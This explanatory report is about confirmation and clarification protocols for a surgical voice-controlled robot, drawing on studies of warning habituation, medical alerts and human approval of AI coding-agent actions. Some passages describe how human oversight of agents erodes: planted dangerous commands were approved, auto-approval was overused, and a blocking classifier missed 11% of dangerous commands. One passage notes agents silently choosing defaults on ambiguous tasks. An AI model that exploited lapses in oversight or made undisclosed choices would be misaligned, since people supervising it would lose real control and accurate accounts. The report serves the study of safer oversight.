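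In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues showed people the same pop-up message repeatedly and then changed part of its text. With more repetitions, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third. The effect may be smaller in surgery because surgeons have more reason to pay attention than people in an online experiment, but surgeons are also doing a much more demanding task at the same time.

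### Approving what AI agents do

AI coding agents, which write and run programs, provide more recent evidence. Many of them ask permission before running a command, much as a robot asks for explicit confirmation before moving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. It is hard to tell from that figure alone how closely users read the requests, because most of the commands are probably safe.

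Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was also comparing human approval with an automatic check that it wanted customers to adopt. The decline within a session may partly reflect differences between people, since testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, a surgeon who has approved 50 correct read-backs may well miss an error in the next one.

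In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software workers said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests, especially when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request gave the user too little information to judge it.

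Approval also rises over longer periods. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Over about seven months, the approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and reviewers wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over that period.

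The agents may have improved, which would justify higher approval and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. Most of the reviews also didn't end in approval.

### What an interruption costs

A question can be a burden even if the person listens carefully. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) examined when a household robot should ask about people's belongings. Eighteen people wore smart glasses while they put away five objects in a simulated home. In one round the robot asked questions during the task, such as what they used a cup for, and in another it saved its questions until the end. In a third, people decided for themselves what to tell it.

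| Rating from 1 to 7 (higher is worse) | Questions during the task | Questions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | 3.20 | 2.28 |
| Need to recall what they had been doing | 3.56 | 5.33 |
| Overall workload | 3.09 | 3.01 |

Holding questions until the task was finished made people work harder to remember, a difference that is well supported. It also reduced interruption, though that difference could be due to chance, and the overall workload was about the same. Eleven of the 18 people preferred questions during the task, and some said that answering was easy with the object in their hand. Others preferred to finish first. Pausing while handling a cup does no harm, so a surgeon may mind interruptions more than these participants did.

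The wording of a request also affects the workload of the person following it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people tried to help a robot recover from failures by following requests that other people had written. Across 1,302 trials, the helpers reported lower workload when they found the request clearer (correlation of −0.68 for novices and −0.60 for experts). Easier problems may have produced both clearer requests and less work, so the study doesn't show how much improving the wording would reduce workload.

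The number of interruptions also matters, but it has been studied less than their timing. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested it with 48 people supervising simulated software agents on tasks of 8 to 16 steps, such as filling a shopping cart. People checked the work either only at the end or also at points along the way. A model chose those points by weighing the time for each check against the time to find and redo mistakes.

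Adding the intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Most of the saving came when the error occurred early in the task, but when it occurred late, the checks made the task 4.5% longer. The benefit would probably be smaller with a reliable agent, because the researchers planted an error in six of the seven trials. They didn't ask participants to check every step, so the experiment can't show when checks become too frequent.

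*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared robots that asked questions at different rates over several days in simulated homes with simulated people. Asking more often did not reliably make the robot more efficient. The version that asked most often was highly accurate, but versions trained to decide when to ask were also accurate and asked fewer questions. Simulated people don't get tired of questions, so the experiment leaves out habituation.

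Few studies measure how people respond to a real robot's questions over weeks, although the phone experiment suggests that attention can fall sharply in that time. The experiments by Hu, Zhou and their colleagues used short sessions, and neither measured whether people trust a robot less or think it less competent when it asks more questions. Skantze's route-finding study offers only a hint about this, because the messages linked with feeling less successful came from another person and were signs of failure rather than useful questions.

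### When confirming everything lets more errors through

More confirmations can lead to more wrong actions if they make the surgeon much less attentive. In the earlier example, a robot received 1,000 instructions and misheard 30. Suppose one robot asks for explicit confirmation of all 1,000, and the surgeon soon says "yes" automatically and catches only 14% of the mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did. Another robot asks for confirmation of only 100, and the surgeon listens carefully and catches 89% of the mistakes among them, as the controllers in Cardosi's recordings did.

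Both attention figures are assumptions borrowed from other kinds of work. The result also depends on which instructions the robot confirms. The last column assumes that the 100 it chooses, a tenth of the total, include half of its mistakes.

| | Confirms everything | Confirms a random tenth | Confirms a well-chosen tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmations | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistakes among them | 30 | 3 | 15 (assumed) |
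| Share the surgeon catches (assumed) | 14% | 89% | 89% |
| Mistakes caught | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Wrong actions | 26 | 27 | 17 |
| Time at six seconds each | 100 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The robot that confirms every instruction lets through nine more wrong actions than the one that chooses well which instructions to confirm, and it takes ten times as long. But confirming fewer instructions doesn't help by itself. If the robot confirms a random tenth of them, the surgeon pays more attention to each confirmation, but that doesn't quite make up for the mistakes the robot never asks about.

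The advantage would also disappear if the surgeon's attention declined less than assumed. A surgeon who caught 45% of mistakes while confirming everything would catch about as many as the attentive surgeon does with the well-chosen tenth. If the surgeon caught 50%, the robot that confirms everything would carry out slightly fewer wrong actions, but it would still take 90 minutes longer.

Counting all mistakes equally hides the most important effect, which is that unnecessary questions about the tray make opening a vessel less safe. If 20 of every 1,000 instructions open a clamp on a vessel, and the robot misreads 2% of these, as in the earlier example, it makes four such mistakes in 10,000 instructions. Both robots confirm every vessel opening, but the inattentive surgeon lets through about 3.4 of the four mistakes and the attentive one about 0.4.

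### Confirming by risk

The simplest remedy is to save explicit confirmation for actions that could do serious harm, as in the classes set out earlier. People may also pay more attention to requests that matter. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run single commands. Plans are more often a matter of taste, though, so attention doesn't explain all of that difference.

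Anthropic's remedy is a program that checks each command and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that Anthropic had swapped into the testers' sessions, and it did no worse as sessions got longer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those with the automatic check contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users mostly chose which method to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

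A robot could similarly use software, such as a second speech recogniser, to check routine actions and ask the surgeon to confirm only the dangerous ones. But nobody would then review the actions the software approves. The automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, even though these were clearly dangerous. An operating-room robot that mistook a clamp on an artery for one on spare tubing would open the clamp without asking the surgeon.

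Hospitals face the same choice with drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* recommends raising the threshold for triggering them and regularly reviewing the most frequent ones. At the teaching hospital, fixing the alert for one combination of blood thinners could have removed up to half of all alerts. A robot's log might likewise show that a single phrase, such as "the clamp", causes most of its questions. Agreeing on what that phrase means would be safer than raising the threshold for all questions, because the robot would still ask about other phrases.

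According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users of coding agents turn on automatic approval more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for mistakes instead of approving each action. A surgeon could supervise the robot this way while it fetches instruments from the tray. This approach wouldn't work for the clamp on the vessel, because the surgeon might not notice a mistake until the clamp opened.

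### Waiting for a pause and grouping questions

If a question isn't urgent, the robot can wait until the surgeon puts down an instrument or finishes a stitch. In the smart-glasses study, one person wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Another had already moved on to later objects while the system was still asking about the first. A robot that delays a question therefore has to check that the question still matters before asking it.

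A surgeon could say "not now" to postpone a question about the tray, and the robot would ask again at the next pause. The delay can make a useful question come too late, which Lingard classes as an occasion failure. If the question is about a vessel, the robot should treat "not now" as an instruction to keep the clamp closed, and still alert the team when the agreed waiting time runs out.

Grouping questions reduces interruptions. During a pause, the robot could ask, "For the next step, straight or curved clamp? And do you want it ready or in your hand?" Questions about upcoming steps are easy to group because the surgeon can answer them without recalling anything, but questions about past events are harder to postpone, as the recall ratings in the smart-glasses study suggest.

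Answering several checks at once also takes more effort than answering one. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, adding intermediate checks cut the average time per check by 38%, because people had fewer steps to review at once. A surgeon who hears four questions together may answer only the last. Two questions at a time seems a sensible limit, though nobody has tested it in an operating room. The robot should always ask for confirmation to open a vessel separately, so that a "yes" can't refer to something else.

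### Remembering answers

A robot that asks "straight or curved?" every ten minutes and always hears "curved" should stop asking. Repeats are also a large part of the problem with medical alerts. In Ancker's data, about a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts repeated an earlier alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how software can identify an allergy alert as probably false when records show that the patient has tolerated the drug.

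A remembered answer may not fit a new case. Suppose the surgeon means the curved clamp nine times out of ten when asking for "the clamp", and bringing the wrong one wastes 20 seconds. If the robot always brings the curved clamp, it loses an average of 0.1 × 20 = 2 seconds per request, slightly less than the 2.4 seconds it takes to ask "Straight or curved?" If the surgeon wants the curved clamp only seven times out of ten in a later part of the operation, the average loss rises to 6 seconds. The robot would now do better to ask, but because it has stopped asking, it isn't collecting the answers that would reveal the change.

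He and colleagues found that stored history helped when the same person stayed in the same home, but was less reliable when the person, the home or both changed. In surgery, the robot should therefore discard an answer when the surgeon changes, the operation enters a new stage or someone adds a clamp to the tray. It could also ask again occasionally to check that the answer still holds, though this would add a few needless questions.

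People also give broader permission than they may realise. Some coding agents let the user approve a command once or allow similar ones for the rest of the session. Anthropic found that 43% of its active command-line users had created rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A surgeon who says "yes, and don't ask again" about one clamp could give the robot permission to open the next. The robot should never reuse a yes to opening a vessel clamp, because the surgeon gave it for one vessel at one moment.

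The robot should also state what it has remembered. One person in the smart-glasses study complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what the answer was. If the robot at the tray says "Curved clamp, as before," the surgeon knows what it is bringing and why it didn't ask. If the clamp is wrong, the surgeon can then correct the remembered answer as well as the immediate mistake.

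### Changing the form of the check

A spot of light on the curved clamp, or a line of text on the console screen, could replace many spoken read-backs. Both are quiet but easy to miss, and they don't prevent habituation, since the warnings people learned to ignore in the computer experiments were also on screens. Lights and text are best for actions at the tray, where it doesn't matter much if the surgeon overlooks one.

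Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation. In the field experiment by Vance and colleagues, some students saw warnings that changed in appearance, for example with a new animation. After three weeks, they rejected 76% of the forbidden apps, compared with 55% for students who always saw the same design. Their odds of rejecting a forbidden app halved about every 58 warnings, compared with every 26 for the other group. Attention still declined when the warnings varied, so people still need to be shown fewer of them.

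Varying a robot's confirmations conflicts with the earlier advice to use fixed sentence patterns, but the robot could keep the words the same and vary the sound before them. This hasn't been tested with spoken confirmations, and an unfamiliar sound could distract the surgeon. Only the few confirmations for dangerous actions are worth that risk.

Making people do something with the information may work better. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested several ways of drawing attention to the changed text in their pop-up message. In two versions, people had to interact with the text before continuing, and repeating the message more times didn't reduce the share who responded to the change.

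The nearest spoken equivalent is the specific phrase described earlier, in which the surgeon names the clamp instead of saying "yes". A surgeon could still repeat the robot's words without thinking, so the robot might leave the name out and ask, "Which clamp shall I open?" If the surgeon answers "the lower one" and the robot planned to open the upper one, the robot can catch the mistake even if the surgeon hasn't noticed it. The robot should then read back the new choice and wait for a yes. This takes longer than an ordinary confirmation and would be tiresome at the tray, but it is reasonable before opening a vessel.

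### Limiting the number of questions

A designer can also set a maximum number of questions per hour. If a robot received 100 instructions an hour, the detector in the earlier example would trigger about 26 questions, 18 of them needless. With a limit of ten, the robot would have to choose the most useful ones, which it could do using the penalty for recent questions described earlier.

The *PACT* robots had a question budget of this kind and had to act on their best guess once they had used it up. That may be acceptable in a simulated home, but a surgical robot that used up its budget on questions about the tray could then open a vessel without asking. The limit should therefore cover only questions about actions that are easy to undo, and explicit confirmations for dangerous actions shouldn't count towards it. If the robot has reached the limit and is unsure which of two clamps is wanted,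 it can put both within reach instead of guessing.

He and colleagues also proposed a score for judging whether a robot asks too much. It divides the share of steps on which the robot helps correctly by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that helps correctly on 80% of steps and asks a question on every second step scores 0.8 ÷ 1.5 = 0.53. One that helps correctly on 70% of steps and asks on every tenth scores higher, at 0.7 ÷ 1.1 = 0.64.

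That may be the right choice for household help, but the score counts every mistake as equally serious. A robot that opened vessel clamps correctly 98% of the time without asking would score 0.98, while one that always asked and never made a mistake would score 0.5. A hospital should use such a score only within a class of actions whose mistakes do similar harm.

No study supports a particular number of questions per hour for an operating room. A team could start with a low limit for the tray, track how often the surgeon sends an instrument back, and raise the limit if wrong instruments become a nuisance. If the surgeon starts answering "yes" to questions such as "Straight or curved?", the robot is probably asking too often.

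## Testing whether a protocol works

Many of the numbers suggested so far, such as two questions at a time or a one-second pause over the tray, are based on judgement rather than trials with surgeons. A hospital would have to test them together and measure the time and attention a protocol takes as well as the errors it prevents.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
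|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | Movements that didn't match what the speaker wanted, with separate totals for the tray and the vessel | Dropped clamps and missed grasps are mechanical errors and need their own count |
| Missed questions | Wrong readings that the robot acted on without asking | Lucky guesses hide some, so researchers should also count every unclear instruction on which the robot simply acted |
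| Needless questions | Questions about an instruction the robot had already read correctly | Nobody can count these unless the software stores its best reading before it asks |
| Wrong confirmations accepted | The share of wrong read-backs that the surgeon approves or lets pass | Wrong read-backs are rare, so researchers have to plant some |
| Time per task | From the first word of the instruction until the surgeon has the right clamp | Stopping the clock at the first delivery flatters a robot that guesses |
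| Workload by questionnaire | Ratings of mental demand, effort, frustration and so on after each session | People answer from memory, and busy staff may not answer |
| Workload by a second task | How quickly the surgeon presses a pedal when a small light comes on | The light takes some attention too |

The usual workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six ratings and takes only a few minutes, but even that can be too long. Tanjim, Ekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments*, tested a robotic crash cart, a trolley of emergency supplies that helps staff find the right drawer, with 115 health workers at a realistic training event. They got back only 45 workload questionnaires because staff had ten minutes between scenarios. People who answered reported less effort with a cart that spoke than with one that flashed lights or with an ordinary cart, but those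 who had struggled most may not have answered.

The second task avoids this problem because it measures attention while the robot is talking. If surgeons respond to the light much more slowly during read-backs than between them, the read-backs are taking attention away from the operation.

Researchers should also define success before the trial starts. The success rate of the voice assistant VISA ranged from 65.8% to 95.8%, depending on whether repaired and restated commands counted as successes.

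### Why a single score misleads

A robot that always asks for clarification scores 100% on a test that contains only unclear instructions. The table shows how often three robots would choose correctly between asking and acting. The third performs like the detector in the earlier example, which classified 85% of unclear instructions and 80% of clear ones correctly.

| Robot | All instructions unclear | Half unclear | One in ten unclear |
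|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| Never asks | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Uses the detector | 85% | 82.5% | 80.5% |

In the last column, which is probably closest to ordinary work, the robot that never asks does best, even though it guesses at every unclear instruction.

A test should report two rates. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports the share of vague tasks on which a language model asks at least one question and the share of clear tasks on which it answers directly. For other tasks, it records how often the model keeps asking after it has everything it needs. Counting questions isn't enough, because *CLEAT* (2026) found that methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions could differ substantially in how well they judged when to ask.

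Rewriting a prompt can change both how often an agent asks needless questions and how often it fails to ask necessary ones. *Ambig-DS* (2026) tested data-analysis agents under two policies. Under the permissive policy, the agents asked many questions about clear tasks, mostly about style, facts they already had or matters outside the task. Under the conservative policy, they asked far fewer of these questions, but on ambiguous tasks they often chose a default without mentioning it. A designer who tracks only needless questions would see the conservative policy as an improvement.

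### A trial for the clamp robot

A trial could use a real operating room with artificial tissue and fluid-filled vessels, so that a wrong movement causes a leak and no injury. Thirty surgeons would each work with three versions of the robot on different days:

- One acts on its best reading and never asks.
- One asks for explicit confirmation of every instruction.
- One follows the classes of action set out earlier, with the cost rule for the tray and explicit confirmation for the vessel.

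Five surgeons would take each of the six possible orders, so that practice doesn't favour one version. Each session would have about 100 instructions:

| Instructions per session | Number |
|---|---|
| Clear requests for something on the tray | 79 |
| Requests that the researchers have made unclear | 10 |
| Ordinary openings of a vessel clamp | 10 |
| Vessel openings with a planted wrong read-back | 1 |

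**Planted ambiguities.** *LHAW* (2026) removes details from complete tasks for software agents to make them underspecified. It counts a question as unnecessary if it asks about any other detail. Surgeons would sound unnatural reading incomplete sentences from a script, so researchers could change the tray instead. A screen shows the surgeon a picture of the clamp to ask for, and the tray also holds a similar clamp. The surgeon chooses the words, but the researchers still know which clamp the surgeon wants. Some surgeons will describe the clamp fully, and the researchers move those requests to the clear group.

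Late in the session, the robot gives a deliberately wrong read-back. The surgeon asks it to open the lower clamp, and it says, "Opening the upper clamp?" The version that never asks has no read-back to falsify, so it opens the lower clamp as asked. Each session should include only one wrong read-back, because a robot that is often wrong would make surgeons unusually suspicious. Surgeons should know that the trial includes planted problems, though this will probably make them somewhat more alert than they would be at work.

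A trial with 30 surgeons will give only a rough estimate of how often they catch the error. If 15 catch it, the true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 69%, and if 27 catch it, from 73 to 98%. The trial could distinguish a bad protocol from a good one, but not a protocol with an 80% catch rate from one with a 90% rate.

**Noise and interruptions.** The researchers can play recordings of suction, alarms and conversation as loud as in real operations. At the crash-cart event, professional actors played relatives who cried, shouted and interrupted the team with questions. In the clamp trial, an actor could ask the surgeon a question just as the robot finishes a read-back, to test whether the robot mistakes the surgeon's answer for a reply to the read-back.

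Synthetic speech is a poor substitute for human speech in a trial. Park and colleagues found that VISA transcribed four synthetic voices more accurately than human speech. The human speakers still had the highest success rate, but only because they restated commands that had failed. The trial needs speakers with different accents, and selecting them by fluency would exclude some of the people it should test. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes a study of 29 people who all met a requirement for fluent English. In several sessions, the robot still couldn't extract enough speech to hold a conversation. A trial should keep such sessions in its results, because a hospital's robot has to work with surgeons whatever their accents.

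A nurse and an anaesthetist should talk during the test session, and a trainee without the authority to give the order should tell the robot to open the vessel clamp. The test should also include requests for things the robot can't do. Park and colleagues made 15 unsupported requests to VISA after saying its wake word, and it treated three as valid.

A small pilot can remove obvious faults before the trial begins. *Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) was a laboratory study of a similar crash cart. In the pilot, the robot said "Kindly open drawer 1." People rummaged through the drawers while they waited for the robot to finish speaking, so the researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" for the main study.

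### What zero errors can show

Each version of the robot would make at least 300 ordinary vessel openings in this trial. Even if a version made no wrong openings, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates the rule behind this figure. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/300.

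In the earlier vessel example, the robot was still wrong 0.2% of the time after asking. At that rate, 300 openings would include no errors about 55% of the time, so a perfect result would not be surprising. The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the robot mainly mishears two or three of the surgeons, 300 openings provide less evidence than the formula suggests.

### Why simulation flatters a protocol

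People may follow a protocol better in a simulation than at work. Fornander, Garrido Granhagen and colleagues (2024), in *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, transcribed videos of Swedish trauma teams treating four real patients and four simulated ones in the same emergency room. They counted an utterance as closed-loop communication if it belonged to an exchange with at least two of the closed-loop steps. A bare "yes" or "OK" didn't count as a read-back.

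| Share of utterances in closed-loop exchanges | Real patients | Simulated patients |
|---|---|---|
| All utterances | 3.6% | 7.7% |
| Utterances about tasks | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Utterances about information | 4.8% | 7.6% |

One explanation is that staff in a training exercise expect someone to judge their communication, so they do what the training recommends. But the cases also differed, because the instructors had designed the simulations to force rapid decisions, while two of the four real patients had stable vital signs. Four cases of each kind are too few to separate these explanations. Either way, surgeons in the clamp trial would probably answer read-backs more conscientiously than a year later.

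Most utterances weren't instructions, so the low percentages don't mean that teams ignored nearly every instruction. Gjøvikli and Valeberg (2023), in *Closed-loop communication in interprofessional emergency teams*, used a more relevant denominator: call-outs, which are messages that someone speaks for others to act on or note. They observed 120 anaesthesia staff in 60 real emergency teams at a Norwegian hospital and recorded 1,626 call-outs. Staff used closed-loop communication for 45% of them.

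Gjøvikli and Valeberg also found that staff used the full exchange more for medication orders and when the speaker made eye contact with the receiver. This suggests that people already save it for messages where an error would matter, much as the third version of the robot does. A robot that required the full exchange for every clamp would be asking for something trained staff do less than half the time.

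After the trial, a hospital could have the robot listen during real operations without speaking or moving. The software would log what the robot would have said and done, and researchers could compare the log with what the nurse handed the surgeon. This would show how often the robot misinterprets real instructions and how many needless questions it would ask. It wouldn't show whether surgeons catch wrong read-backs, because they wouldn't hear any.

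### What observers record and how well they agree

The robot's log records what it heard and did, but not whether a nurse misunderstood a question or the surgeon gave up on one, so the trial also needs observers. *Systematic review of methods for quantifying teamwork in the operating theatre* (Li, Marshall and colleagues, 2018) compares the existing instruments, some of which appear below. On all the agreement scales, 1 means perfect agreement.

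| Instrument | What observers record | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lingard's four types | Each communication failure and its effect | Reasonable on the number of failures, low on which exchanges failed |
| SO-DIC-OR | A checklist of distractions and communication | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| NOTECHS | Ratings of non-technical skills | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| OTAS | Completed tasks and ratings of teamwork | 0.42 to 0.90 |
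| NOTSS | Ratings of a surgeon's non-technical skills | 0.12 to 0.83 |
| TEAM | Ratings of an emergency team | 0.74 for the overall score |
| CoMeT-E, as modified by Fornander and colleagues | The purpose of every utterance | 0.68 to 0.86 after discussion |

The figures are different statistics, so small differences between rows mean little. Training, however, can improve agreement between coders a lot. Fornander's coders began at 0.59 for closed-loop communication and reached 0.80 only after repeatedly comparing and discussing their codes.

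The TEAM result comes from *The TEAM instrument for measuring emergency team performance* (Karlgren, Dahlström and colleagues, 2021). Pairs of observers rated 39 real emergencies, and about 70% of their ratings for composure were the highest possible, which leaves little room to measure improvement. For the same emergencies, observers also used a tablet to count clear orders to a named person, unclear orders, clear confirmations, and unclear or missing confirmations. Those four counts would suit the clamp trial with little change.

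Asking the team to rate itself is less reliable. According to Li and colleagues, members of each profession tended to rate their own profession highest for teamwork.

### Tests with people who use assistive robots

Researchers have tested spoken instructions with users of assistive robots, whose experience is relevant because a robot arm also moves close to their bodies. *VoicePilot* (Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) connected a language model to Obi, a commercial feeding robot, and tested it with 11 older adults without disabilities. An earlier version gave no sign that it had heard a command, and people at a demonstration repeated themselves or became confused. The researchers therefore added sounds to show when the robot had heard its wake phrase, was processing a request or was about to move.

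Each participant attempted five set tasks, up to three times each, and then had seven minutes to eat as they liked. Most completed the tasks within three attempts, but only six of the 11 succeeded on the first attempt when they had to ask for a scoop "quickly". The system scored an average of 73 out of 100 for usability, with individual scores from 50 to 95.

These results are encouraging for a first test, but there was no other version of the robot for comparison. The participants also judged for themselves whether the robot had done what they asked, which is risky for reasons a later study shows.

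In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 18 people aged 74 to 90 adjusted a robot by voice while it scratched their arm, fed them or wiped their forearm. The study compared three versions of the robot. The first changed its movement and replied, either saying what it would change or asking a question. The second changed its movement without replying. The third paused as if it had listened, then carried on as before.

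In the scratching task, where a sticker marked the target, people could tell that the third version had failed. In the wiping task, where they were adjusting the pressure, at least three quarters of them rated that version's success 5 or higher out of 7, and its ratings didn't differ significantly from the full system's. Some said they had felt the pressure change. A surgeon who asks a robot to hold tissue "a little more gently" might make the same mistake, so researchers should measure force and position with sensors.

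The replies made people more confident that the robot had understood, but didn't significantly improve their ratings of success or control. Everyone who commented on the clarifying questions valued them. Opinions about statements such as "I'll go slower" were mixed, and one participant expected them to become annoying over time. Each person took part in only one session, so the study couldn't test that prediction. The robot asked a clarifying question after 17% of utterances, but Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the questions were unnecessary.

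Newer systems aren't necessarily better tested. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly. The first author spoke all 60. The arm stopped on all 20 stop commands, typically 0.21 seconds after the end of the word, but 20 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. A study with wheelchair users is awaiting ethics approval.

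### Signs of failure after deployment

A protocol that passes its trial can still stop working as people get used to it. The software can record several warning signs of this during normal use.

Approvals naturally get somewhat faster as surgeons learn the robot's phrases. But if the surgeon says "yes" before the robot has finished the word "upper", the surgeon can't have checked which clamp it means. The software should ignore such an early yes and ask again. The hospital should repeat the test with deliberately wrong read-backs in regular training sessions, because planting them during real operations would be dangerous.

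When someone gives two similar instructions within a few seconds, usually either the robot misheard the first one or the speaker wasn't sure it had heard. A success rate that counts restated commands hides these problems, so the hospital should track the share of instructions that work the first time.

A surgeon who is tired of the robot's questions may bypass it and ask the nurse for clamps instead. The robot's error rate may then fall because people have stopped giving it the difficult requests. To notice this, the hospital has to compare the number of clamps the robot handed over with the number the team used.

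The help rate can drift over time. A rise may follow a change of instruments or staff. A fall may mean that the robot has improved or that a software update has made the model overconfident. The rate also varies by chance, especially in small samples. A robot with a true help rate of 12% will usually ask for help on 6% to 18% of instructions in a sample of 100, but on 10% to 14% in a sample of 1,000. The hospital should therefore compare weeks rather than single operations. It should also calculate the rate for each speaker, because the average can stay steady even if the robot asks one surgeon for help less and less often and makes up the difference with another, whose accent it recognises poorly.
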